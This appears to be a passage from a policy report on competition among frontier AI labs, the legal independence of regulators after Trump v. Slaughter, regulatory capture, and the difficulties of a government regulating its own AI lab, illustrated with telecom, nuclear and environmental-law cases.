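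The combined share of 91 per cent is little help in judging dominance, because it could mean three labs with about 30 per cent each or one with 75 per cent and two with 8. The share of visits is more useful. ChatGPT's was above the level at which European law presumes dominance, but it had fallen from about 87 per cent a year earlier. The Commission gives less weight to high shares in fast-growing markets with short innovation cycles, because those shares may not last. A European case that OpenAI is dominant in consumer assistants is plausible, though it gets weaker if the share keeps falling, and an American case would be harder to make.

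No lab reached 50 per cent of enterprise spending in Menlo's survey, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration was at least 2,770, well above the threshold American regulators use when reviewing mergers. Positions can also change quickly. In 2023, Menlo had put OpenAI at 50 per cent and Anthropic at 12 per cent.

Estimates of the capability gap vary, and Goldstein and Salib's figure of six months is rough. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2024 that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the benchmark. In October 2025 it put the average lag at about three months. These estimates suggest that developers can catch up quickly once a model is public, but they cannot measure how far ahead a lab is with a model that outsiders have never tested.

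European law also recognises collective dominance, in which several firms hold a dominant position together. If nothing formal links the firms, an authority must show that they can tacitly agree on how to behave and can detect and punish cheating, and that outsiders could not upset the arrangement. Three labs could in principle coordinate prices this way, but they would find it difficult while each could win customers from the others with its next release.

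### Does the market tend toward monopoly?

An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all the demand more cheaply than two or more firms could. In symbols, with *C* as the cost of producing a given quantity:

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the most capable AI models tend toward natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the whole market at a lower cost than several could. Railways are the standard example, since a second track between two towns costs about as much as the first. Training a model costs a great deal and answering one more question costs little, so the largest developer can spread its training costs over the most customers. One model can also serve many industries, and an established lab has an advantage in obtaining chips, data and specialists.

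Goldstein and Salib reply that training is cheap compared with the demand for the resulting model. They cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, and suggest that OpenAI might spend around $5 billion on answering users' requests, against more than $13 billion in expected revenue for 2025. If two labs each trained such a model and divided the customers between them, their total cost would be $7 billion, compared with $6 billion for one lab. One lab would still be cheaper, so on these figures the market is technically a natural monopoly. But the second training run adds only a sixth to the total cost, and competition could easily be worth that much.

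This calculation leaves out most of what a lab spends on research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and about $2 billion on running its models for users. On those figures, a second lab with the same research budget would raise total computing spending from $7 billion to $12 billion, or by 71 per cent. Some of the extra money would pay for different experiments, which is a benefit of having rivals, but the case for natural monopoly is still stronger than it appears from the cost of a single training run.

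A better argument against expecting a monopoly is that other developers can soon match a leading model for much less money. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months. At a constant price for computation, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million two years later. DeepSeek, for example, reported spending a little over $5 million to train its V3 model, which was better than the original GPT-4. That figure excluded earlier research, but DeepSeek published its methods, so later developers can use much of that research.

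Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a lab with more users will automatically build better models. Since late 2024, labs have relied increasingly on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks whose answers software can check, such as mathematics problems. Progress then depends more on designing good tasks than on collecting conversations. They concede that user data could matter again if models have to learn physical trades by watching people work.

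So far, the market is neither a monopoly nor divided among many firms. Vipra and Korinek wrote before DeepSeek's breakthrough and before reasoning models, and Anthropic has since overtaken OpenAI among businesses. But the shares Fideres reports suggest that the three leading assistants are pulling away from the rest. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the White House National Economic Council, saw no problem in March 2026, saying that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs" and that they overtook one another on benchmarks every week (Bloomberg Law, *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026)). The overtaking is evidence that labs face pressure to improve. The number of labs is weaker evidence of competition, because even five labs with equal shares would give a concentration index of 2,000, which the government's merger guidelines class as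 highly concentrated.

Others who oppose early intervention point to history. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, recalls that Nokia and BlackBerry seemed unbeatable in mobile phones until the iPhone arrived in 2007. He adds that AI developers usually deal with several large technology companies, so no single one can easily cut them off from money or computing power. Truth on the Market's *Don’t Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line* observes that the market has not tipped toward any of the established technology companies. But some digital leads do last, as with Google, which handled about 80 per cent of American searches in 2009 and nearly 90 per cent in 2020.

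Whether a developer keeps its lead in AI may depend on how hard it is for customers to switch. Fideres argues that businesses become tied to a model as they build software connections and custom agents around it and train staff to use it. A rival would then have to be much better to win them over. But AI could make switching easier if models become good enough to convert a setup built for one developer's product to work with another's. The shift of business customers from OpenAI to Anthropic suggests that switching was still fairly easy in 2025, when most firms had built little around any model.

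Goldstein and Salib go further, arguing that some market power may be good. They draw on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize for explaining how new products displace old ones. A lab will invest in a better model only if it expects to profit from it for a while, but it will stop investing if no rival can catch up. Goldstein and Salib think the current market structure may be close to ideal, because about four leaders earn temporary profits that followers soon compete away. They advise doing nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly.

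That advice depends on the leader's reward being temporary, which would no longer be true if the followers fell years behind or the leader stopped releasing its best models. The argument also concerns prices and innovation and doesn't address how a government would restrain a lab it depended on. In a scenario Goldstein and Salib set in 2045, four labs compete so fiercely that they keep only 1 per cent of revenue as profit, yet each takes in $10 trillion a year. Goldstein and Salib describe such companies as immensely powerful despite their lack of market power.

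## What makes a regulator independent

Rules for a state-owned or dominant lab have little force if a minister can dismiss the officials who apply them, or if the lab can win those officials over. An independent regulator is a public body that the law protects from both risks. This protection has several parts, and most regulators lack at least one.

### The parts of independence

| Part | Usual protection | How it can fail |
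|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Fixed terms, and dismissal only for a stated cause | Ministers leave seats empty or press a chair to resign |
| Budget | Fees from industry, or funding for several years at a time | The legislature cuts the money, or the agency comes to rely on one firm's fees |
| Freedom from instruction | A law that forbids ministers to direct decisions | Ministers issue "guidance" or threaten to change the law |
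| Expertise | Staff and equipment to check the firm's claims | The firm pays several times the agency's salaries |
| Distance from the firm | Bans on owning its shares, and waiting periods before taking a job there | Officials soften decisions in the hope of a later job |

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is strong in the first three. Its governors serve 14-year terms, and it pays its costs from its own earnings, so it doesn't need annual funding from Congress. It is less distant from the industry it supervises, because commercial banks elect six of the nine directors of each regional Reserve Bank, although those directors take no part in supervising individual banks.

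The labs pay for New York's RAISE Act office, so it does not compete with schools and roads for money, but it sits in a department whose head the governor appoints. Secure funding can matter more to a regulator's independence than secure tenure. In 1995, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which advised members on scientific questions, by ending its funding.

### Evidence from European telephones

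In the late 1990s, European countries opened their telephone markets to new companies, often while the government still owned much of the old national operator. A new company had to pay that operator an interconnection rate, a per-minute charge for delivering calls to the operator's customers. The regulator had the final say over the rate, and a government that owned the operator gained from a high rate.

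In 2006, the economists Edwards and Waverman used this situation to test whether formal independence changes what regulators decide. They compared rates from 1997 to 2003 in the 15 countries then in the European Union, and scored each regulator on 12 features, such as fixed terms for its members, funding from industry fees and adequate staff. Each feature was worth up to one point, and total scores ranged from 1.5 for Austria in 1998 to 10.25 for Italy in 2003.

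Their regression used 101 observations, each covering one country in one year. It allowed for the share of people living in towns, where networks cost less per customer, and for the general fall in rates over the period. In their preferred version, the extra amount that a fully state-owned operator received, compared with a private one, was (in eurocents per minute):

extra charge = 2.618 − 0.344 × independence score

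At the average score of about 6.5, the extra charge was 0.38 cents, compared with an average rate of 1.07 cents. One more feature of independence would have almost removed the extra charge. Two fewer features would have raised it to about the average rate.

A simpler version of the regression put the extra charge at 0.46 cents and the effect of each feature at 0.20, so about two more features would remove the bias. Edwards and Waverman prefer the first version because they designed it to correct for unmeasured differences between countries. But they built the correction from a ranking of the same scores, so it may not work, and the smaller effect seems safer to rely on. Many rates and scores also stayed the same from year to year. When they used only the first and last years, the results were similar in size but statistically weaker.

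The index covers only formal rules. The United Kingdom scored a middling 5.75, although most industry experts considered its regulator the most independent in the EU. Edwards and Waverman suspect that countries with weak traditions of independence write stronger rules to reassure investors.

For a state-owned lab, the study is good evidence that legal protections for a regulator's independence are worth having. The nearest equivalent to an interconnection rate would be the price that other companies pay to build products on the lab's models. The study offers less support for these protections when a private lab dominates its market, because a regulator's independence from the government made no measurable difference to the interconnection rate where the operator was fully private. Edwards and Waverman warn that this result may apply only to prices in which the owner has a direct financial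 interest.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In the United States, Congress can no longer protect the heads of most regulatory agencies from dismissal. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. Commissioners serve seven-year terms, and a 1914 statute let the president remove one only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He gave none of those reasons, saying instead that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities.

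Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. It relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection for the same agency after President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed a commissioner. On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court reversed the reinstatement order by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held that the protection violates the separation of powers and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*.

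The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a president, who must see that the laws are faithfully executed. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that because a president cannot do this alone, he must be able to remove the people who do it for him. Roberts relied on the first Congress, which accepted in 1789 that the president could dismiss heads of departments, and on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which let a president dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent.

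*Humphrey's Executor* had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Roberts replied that the agency writes binding rules, decides cases against companies in-house and sues them in court, under about 80 statutes, and he considered all of this executive work. In his view, an agency that applies a law of Congress to private parties is exercising executive power, whatever Congress calls it.

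Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) summarises her argument that the Constitution has no clause on removal and that the convention that wrote it did not debate the subject. She concluded that the Constitution left the matter to Congress and the president, who had been creating independent commissions together since 1887. She also argued that some decisions, including those on nuclear energy, should depend on expertise as well as on who holds office.

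Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but was uneasy about the result. Congress gave these agencies power to make rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it thought they would be independent, and the president now controls those powers too. Gorsuch wrote that a company out of favour might survive one agency's investigation, then face a hostile rule from a second and a prosecution that began with a third. Congress could take the powers back, but if the president vetoed the bill, it would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. An AI lab that refused a president's request would be exposed to this pressure, while one that pleased him could hope for protection.

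Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling changed. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expects a relatively minor increase in executive power. This view has some support, as the law firm Weil notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, was already calling his agency the "Trump-Vance FTC". But Gillian Metzger, an administrative law scholar at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the opinion's language was "exceptionally broad". She noted that it made no exception for laws protecting ordinary civil servants from arbitrary dismissal. If later cases extend the ruling to civil servants, a president could replace an agency's engineers as well as its leaders.

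### The Federal Reserve exception

On the same day, the Court voted five to four against letting President Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. Roberts again wrote the opinion. Trump had written to Cook in August 2025 that he was dismissing her over mortgage fraud she had allegedly committed before taking office.

The majority ruled narrowly, holding that the Federal Reserve Act's provision for removal "for cause" entitles a governor to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, perhaps only in writing. Cook had received neither. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify her dismissal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026).

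The majority went further on one point, holding that Congress may protect the Federal Reserve's governors because the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress created in 1791 and 1816, had also operated outside the president's full control. The administration had not disputed this protection. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the exception and *Slaughter*.

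An AI regulator could hardly use the same argument, because no agency of the founding period resembles it. A court that reasoned from the harm of political interference might accept a looser comparison, since a president could abuse control over either AI or money. But the majority relied on history, and nothing in either opinion suggests that a modern technology would qualify.

### What remains of an independent US AI regulator

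*How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation* (Wilf-Townsend, 2026) concludes that the ruling has ended one of the most popular proposals for governing AI, an independent federal agency. This is surely right about an agency that could license labs, write binding rules or sue. A president could dismiss its head for fining a lab he favoured, or for not fining one that had defied him.

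Congress could still protect the agency's independence by funding it from fees, paying engineers more than the civil service scale allows and barring staff from owning shares in AI companies. The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress could require a quorum, or more than a simple majority, before a commission acts. If three of a commission's five members came from the president's party, a rule requiring four votes would give the other party a veto.

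Such rules would make it harder for a president to turn the agency against a lab, but they could not make it act against a lab he wanted to protect. He could dismiss both members from the other party, and the agency would stop working because the remaining three commissioners could never reach four votes. This is a realistic worry, since the FTC had only two commissioners after the dismissals, both from the president's party, as The National Law Review points out.

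State governments are the best substitute at present. The president cannot dismiss the attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois, whom voters elect, and all three can sue labs under their states' new laws. But they have few technical staff, and Congress could override those laws. They would also find it very hard to regulate a federally owned lab.

Federal judges have stronger protection than any regulator. They serve for life, and Congress may not cut their pay. But judges can act only when somebody brings a case, usually after the harm has happened, and they depend on the parties for technical evidence.

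Congress also has its own offices, such as the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The president cannot remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. The law firm Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) interprets *Slaughter* as leaving room for such bodies. If Congress gave it access, such an office could examine labs and publish its findings. It could not punish them, because the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. It would also depend on Congress for money. In 2025 a House committee proposed cutting the Government Accountability Office's budget by nearly half, though the cut did not become law.

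Wilf-Townsend thinks the ruling strengthens the case for private auditors. They hold no government office, so a president cannot dismiss them. But they need a licence, and if a federal agency issues it, the president controls the people who can revoke it. A state agency would avoid that problem. Auditors also have a reason to please the labs if the labs choose and pay them. Licensed auditors could supply expertise that the attorneys general lack, but they could not replace an authority with power to impose penalties.

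### Regulators in Brussels and London

The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act through its AI Office, has more power over frontier labs than any American agency. It is a political body, but the EU's treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but a national leader cannot dismiss the responsible commissioner to protect a favoured company from a fine.

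The Commission also promotes the industry it regulates. In February 2025 it announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. Its AI Office has units that support European AI as well as units that supervise models. Officials who want the investment plan to succeed may hesitate to burden the companies it is meant to help.

This conflict is limited for now, since most of the frontier labs the Commission supervises are American. It would be sharper over Mistral, the French lab that European politicians often present as their alternative to OpenAI. Firm enforcement against American companies risks retaliation against Europe's exporters, which the treaties' ban on giving commissioners orders does not prevent. In August 2025, President Trump threatened to put tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. Moving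 enforcement to a separate EU agency would reduce the conflict over European labs but do little about the threat of retaliation.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decides its own cases, but ministers choose its chair. In January 2025 the government pushed out the chair, Marcus Bokkerink, about halfway through his five-year term because it wanted the authority to do more for economic growth. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, replaced him on an interim basis. Ministers gave no instruction about any particular case, but the authority's other officials could see from Bokkerink's removal what the government wanted.

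The CMA continued to act against large technology companies with Gurr as chair. In October 2025, it designated Google and Apple as having "strategic market status", which allows it to impose special rules on them. The change of chair therefore didn't give the industry control of the CMA, but it may have affected which cases the CMA chose not to open. Outsiders can rarely observe those decisions.

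### Capture by the regulated firm

Laws against ministerial interference do nothing to stop regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favor the body it regulates. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, because a company has much more at stake than any member of the public. If a rule costs one lab $1 billion and saves each American $3, the lab will hire lawyers to fight it, but few people will write a letter to support it.

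Lobbying is the most visible way for a developer to influence its regulator. OpenAI spent $1.76 million lobbying the federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. Far more money now goes into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025. The first candidate it said it would oppose was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Such spending can influence a regulator indirectly, since legislators decide its powers and budget.

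A lab's knowledge of its own models gives it influence over its regulator, even if nobody intends it. The lab knows how it trained a model, which tests the model failed and what a proposed safeguard would cost. An agency that cannot run its own tests must rely on what the lab reports or regulate without that information. It may then write rules around the measurements the lab already makes, because it knows of no others.

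Hiring could solve that problem, but it can also bring the regulator closer to the firm. Most people who understand frontier models have worked at a lab or could do so for much more money. OpenAI's employees received an average of about $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to The Wall Street Journal, while pay on the main US civil service scale stops just below $200,000. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US government's AI Safety Institute, left in early 2025 and joined Anthropic soon afterwards. There is no sign that the prospect of a job at a lab influenced her work at the institute. But an official who expects to apply to a lab has a reason to stay on good terms with it, and a long ban on such moves would discourage good engineers from joining the government.

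The United States has moved in the wrong direction by planning cuts to the FTC's staff and budget. The agency had about 1,315 staff at the start of the 2025 financial year, and Ferguson told Congress that he intended to cut that to about 1,100. The administration asked for $383.6 million for the agency in 2026, a tenth less than the year before. That money has to cover mergers, fraud, privacy and all the FTC's other work, so only a small part of it could go to AI.

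None of this proves that any lab has captured a regulator. In a 2024 study, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about how companies might influence regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which a company shapes which problems officials consider, and nine mentioned control of information. The interviews suggest where to look for capture, but they record experts' worries and do not trace a decision that a company changed. Showing capture would require evidence that a regulator repeatedly departed from the public interest because of what the industry did. Such evidence is scarce in AI, partly because the frontier laws are new and officials have made few decisions under them.

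### Independence and democratic control

The best argument against independent regulators, which Roberts made in *Slaughter*, is that voters cannot remove them. If the president controls every agency, people know whom to blame for a bad decision and can vote against him or his party, but he can deny responsibility for a decision made by an independent commission. Roberts added that an agency shielded from the president does not escape politics, because Congress gains influence over it instead. The objection is especially strong for AI, since a regulator might have to decide whether the public may use a powerful technology at all.

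Germany had subjected some of its data protection authorities to supervision by state governments, and argued that democracy required it. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument in *Commission v Germany* (2010). Parliament or the government could still appoint the authorities' heads, and parliament could define their powers and require them to report to it. The authorities also remained subject to the law and to review by the courts. An agency that must give reasons for its decisions is often easier to hold to account than a minister who intervenes privately.

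This reply works only if the statute is reasonably precise. A law that required a commission to keep AI "safe and beneficial" would leave the commission to make nearly every important choice, and a court would have little to measure its decisions against. Legislators should therefore settle the large questions, such as which risks justify stopping a release, and leave the regulator to judge whether a particular model presents those risks.

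Elections are also a weak check on a government that owns the lab. Voters choose a government once every few years, based on taxes, wars and many other issues, and are unlikely to change their vote over one suppressed safety report. An independent official adds to democratic control because voters cannot punish a failure that the government has hidden.

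## When the state regulates its own developer

If the US government built a frontier lab and told a federal agency to regulate it, the president could dismiss the heads of both, and voters would blame him if either failed. The Energy Department, which already owns 17 national laboratories, would be a natural place for such a lab. Its record with nuclear weapons plants is one of several that suggest how well a government regulates its own operations.

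### Why one agency cannot easily coerce another

In *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977, now in National Affairs' archive), the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal argued that one government agency can seldom force another to change its behaviour. They concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible", which Konisky and Teodoro (2015) quote in *When Governments Regulate Governments*. Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, divides Wilson and Rachal's argument into four obstacles and doubts several of them.

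One obstacle to regulating a state-owned organization is the lack of a financial threat. The government can threaten to withhold Medicare payments from a private hospital, but veterans' hospitals get their own budget from Congress. Koppell replies that the threat is blunt even against private hospitals, because carrying it out would hurt patients. This suggests that the threat's force depends less on who owns the hospital than on whether patients can go elsewhere. A contract with an AI lab that had no rival would be just as hard to cancel, whoever owned the lab.

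Public bodies can also defend a violation by citing another public goal. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company whose mission was to supply cheap electricity, had a worse environmental record than most private utilities. Koppell objects that regulators of private firms balance goals too, as when aviation officials both police airlines and promote air travel. But a private airline cannot claim that Congress told it to keep fares low. A federal lab ordered to stay ahead of China could offer a similar excuse for skipping a safety test, and the White House might well accept it.

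Wilson and Rachal's point about control is stronger. A regulator can take a private company to court, but it has no say over another agency's budget, staff or structure. According to Davies and Probst's *Regulating Government* (2001), the Supreme Court accepted in 1949 that one part of the federal government could sue another. But since the Reagan administration, the Justice Department, which represents nearly all federal agencies in court, has refused to bring such suits, on the theory that the president should settle disputes within the executive branch. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can still issue orders and penalties to other agencies, and the same theory prevents those agencies from challenging them in court. Some officials nevertheless told Davies and Probst that the EPA was "toothless" without the power to sue.

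Koppell compared eight case studies of public bodies with eight of private ones, and found that courts were active in four of the public cases but only two of the private ones. He thinks this directly contradicts Wilson and Rachal, who thought that courts could not settle disputes between agencies. However, those four public cases all concerned local bodies, such as schools and a housing authority. Courts were passive in the TVA case, which was the only one in the sample about a federal agency.

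The remaining obstacle is that agencies have political allies. The TVA lost in court over its Tellico Dam, which threatened an endangered fish, and then obtained an exemption from Congress. Koppell points out that private companies lobby too, often with more money. The TVA did not always win, either. Robert Durant's dissertation, *EPA, TVA, and pollution control*, examines the EPA's attempts to limit the TVA's sulphur dioxide and hot-water discharges during the 1970s. The TVA resisted the sulphur limits for years, and the EPA alone did not overcome that resistance. Lawsuits by states and citizens' groups, and a new chairman appointed by President Carter, led the TVA to agree to large cuts in 1978.

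### Why a fine may not hurt

If a safety agency fines a private lab $100 million, the lab's shareholders lose that money, and the board may cut the chief executive's bonus or dismiss him. If the agency fines a federal lab, the money moves to the Treasury, and the lab's director personally loses nothing. Congress can then restore the lab's budget. If it doesn't, the lab has to cut something, possibly the safety work whose neglect led to the fine.

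The lab may not be able to pay a penalty, because federal managers can spend money only for purposes Congress has approved. In 1999 Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, angry about a penalty against an Army base in his state, added a clause to a spending bill that barred the Defense Department from paying environmental penalties without specific approval from Congress. Davies and Probst report that President Clinton said he was "troubled" by the clause but signed the bill because the military needed the money.

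Penalties on individuals avoid this problem. In 1989 a federal jury convicted three civilian managers at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland of illegally handling hazardous waste. They argued that they shared the government's immunity, but an appeals court rejected this in *United States v. Dee* (1990). Each received probation and community service. A similar law for AI could make a lab's director personally liable for concealing a dangerous test result. But federal prosecutors also work for the president, who might not want to embarrass a government lab.

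### Do public bodies break the law more often?

Wilson and Rachal offered examples of disobedient agencies but did not compare them with private firms. Konisky and Teodoro made that comparison for two American environmental laws. Their Clean Air Act records covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11 per cent of the power plants and 18 per cent of the hospitals. Their Safe Drinking Water Act records covered 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, each serving at least 10,000 people. Governments owned 89 per cent of these utilities.

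They used regressions to compare public facilities with similar private ones in the same state and year. For air, they controlled for a facility's type, whether it was a major source of pollution, and its earlier inspections and violations. For water, they controlled for the utility's size, age and water source. In both comparisons, they also controlled for local income, poverty, unemployment and ethnic make-up.

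| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the air law in a year | 9 per cent more likely | Yes |
| Serious, often persistent, breach of the air law | 20 per cent more likely | Yes |
| Health violations of the water law | 14 per cent more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations of the water law | 29 per cent more | Yes |
| Any sanction after an air violation | 1 per cent less likely | No |
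| Fine after an air violation | 20 per cent less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a water violation | 3 per cent less likely | No |

The evidence that public bodies violate these laws more often is fairly good, though the differences are small in absolute terms. About 5 per cent of the plants and hospitals were serious air violators in a typical year, and public ownership raised that probability by about one percentage point. When Konisky and Teodoro included every type of facility that reports under the air law, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Davies and Probst had earlier found that public water systems obeyed the drinking-water law better than private ones, but they considered their data inadequate. The evidence that regulators punish public bodies more lightly is weaker, because only the result on air-pollution fines is statistically significant. Konisky warned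 against simplistic conclusions, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

Konisky and Teodoro give two reasons for the difference. A private utility can usually pass the cost of compliance on to its customers, while a public one has to persuade politicians to raise charges or taxes. The public utility also has less reason to fear punishment, because the regulator may depend on its services and cannot realistically shut it down. Both reasons would apply to a federal lab that depended on annual funding from Congress.

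The result for monitoring violations is the most relevant to AI. A utility commits a monitoring violation when it takes too few samples, reports a problem late or fails to tell the public about it. These are management failures and have little to do with the quality of the local river. The new state AI laws also consist largely of reporting duties. However, the study may understate the problem for a federal lab, because most of the public utilities were local and their regulators worked for a different level of government.

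### Two nuclear regulators

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission the conflicting jobs of promoting and licensing civilian nuclear power. In 1956 the commission's safety advisers warned that they lacked the information to say that Fermi 1, a reactor proposed near Detroit, would be safe at that site. The commission kept the warning from the public and approved construction two months later. Part of the reactor's core melted in 1966, though the accident harmed nobody outside the plant. In 1965 scientists working for the commission had estimated that the worst accident at a large reactor could kill 45,000 people. The commission did not release their work until 1973, under legal pressure.

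The commission built a licensing system from nothing, and no accident at a reactor it licensed killed a member of the public. In 1961 it also tried to contain the conflict by separating its regulatory staff from the staff who promoted reactors, but both groups still reported to the same commissioners.

In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. It gave civilian licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. The new regulator no longer had to promote reactors, but it inherited its staff from the old commission. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator's work. Separating regulation from promotion was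 necessary, but it took years and the accident to change the new agency's habits.

The reform also left the weapons plants to regulate themselves. After scandals over leaks and neglected reactors, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in 1988. The board can inspect the plants, demand documents and compel witnesses to testify, but it cannot fine anyone or close a plant. It sends recommendations to the energy secretary, who must publish a reply to each one and explain any final refusal to Congress.

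This has worked moderately well. When the country stopped producing weapons material, the department left plutonium and other unstable materials in tanks and ageing containers. In 1994 the board recommended converting them to safer forms. The department agreed and eventually treated most of the material, but it missed so many of its own deadlines that the board issued a second recommendation in 2000. But in 2018 the department issued an order restricting the board's access to staff, documents and some buildings. The board objected but could not enforce its rights, and Congress had to strengthen them by law in 2019.

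A board of this kind could put engineers inside a federal AI lab and force the government to answer their warnings in public. Congress may also have more freedom to protect the board's members from dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*, because the board would not apply law to private parties, though the Supreme Court has not decided that point. But a lab could train and use a dangerous model within months, whereas nuclear waste can remain in a tank for years while officials argue. The board would therefore need at least the power to delay a release until the government had replied.

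### Which American laws would bind a federal lab

States can regulate the federal government only with permission from Congress, and courts read that permission narrowly. The leading case is *Hancock v. Train* (1976). Kentucky had told federal sites in the state to apply for air-pollution permits. The sites declined, though according to the Supreme Court's opinion, each gave or offered the state the information requested on the application form. The Clean Air Act required federal sites to obey state "requirements respecting control and abatement of air pollution", but the court held that these requirements did not include getting permits. In a companion case on water pollution, it held that states could regulate federal installations only where Congress's permission was "clear and unambiguous".

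The sites still had to meet state pollution standards, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Other End-of-Term Supreme Court Decisions* (1976) explains, but the states had lost their usual means of enforcing them. Congress restored the permit requirement for air pollution the following year. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court similarly held that Congress had not agreed to let states fine federal sites for past violations of the water and hazardous-waste laws. A few months later, Congress allowed such fines for hazardous-waste violations, but not for water violations.

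Congress has passed no law that lets states regulate a federal AI lab. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would therefore almost certainly not bind one, even if their definitions covered government bodies. Hiring a private contractor to run the lab, as the Energy Department does at most of its laboratories, would probably make no difference. In *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), the Supreme Court said that a federal plant keeps its protection from direct state regulation even when a contractor operates it.

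Even if Congress gave permission, a federal lab could be exempt from the state laws' heavier duties because of their $500 million revenue threshold. The lab could receive $10 billion a year from Congress and sell nothing. If a court did not count that funding as revenue, the lab would not have to publish a safety framework, while a much smaller private competitor would.

US antitrust law has a similar gap. After the US Postal Service ended its contract with Flamingo Industries, a mail-sack maker, the company sued, alleging that the Postal Service was trying to suppress competition and create a monopoly in mail-sack production. In *United States Postal Service v. Flamingo Industries* (2004), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the antitrust claim. Congress had allowed people to sue the Postal Service, but the antitrust laws apply to a "person", and the court held that the Postal Service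 was part of the United States and not a separate person. It noted, for example, that the Postal Service could not set prices or close a post office on its own. The ruling also covered the Postal Service's businesses outside its mail monopoly.

A lab inside a federal department would have at least as good a defence. The defence is less certain for a lab that Congress set up as a separate corporation. In a case about the American Red Cross, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) argued that the antitrust laws expressly cover corporations that exist under federal law, and that a government connection usually does not exempt them. Congress could settle the question by stating in the lab's founding statute that antitrust law applies. It did something similar in 2006, when it extended the antitrust laws to the Postal Service's work outside the mail monopoly, such as parcel delivery.

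### European law on bodies that regulate and compete

EU competition law applies to public and private companies alike. Article 106 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids member states from maintaining measures that breach the competition rules in favour of public companies or companies they have given special rights. Companies that provide a public service, such as rural post, are exempt only where the rules would prevent them from providing it.

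The EU's Court of Justice has applied this article to companies that regulate their own competitors. Belgium's state telephone company, RTT, ran the national network and sold telephones. It also set the technical standards for telephones and decided which ones customers could connect. It sued GB-Inno-BM, a retailer that sold cheaper telephones without RTT's approval. In *RTT v GB-Inno-BM* (1991), the court held that Belgium could not give these powers to a company that competed in the same market. RTT pointed out that nobody had shown it treating a competitor unfairly, but the court ruled that the conflict of interest was enough.

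*MOTOE* (2008) extended this reasoning to a private body with public powers. Greek law required anyone holding a motorcycle race to get consent from ELPA, a motoring club that organised races and sold sponsorship for them. A rival federation, MOTOE, could not get permission for its races and sued the Greek state. The court held that a state cannot give a competitor such a power without limits on its use and some form of review.

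A member state therefore could not let its national AI lab certify other developers' models. It could still own the lab if it put certification in a separate office, since Article 106 does not forbid public ownership. The competition rules apply only to economic activity, so a lab that worked solely for the army or police would probably fall outside them.

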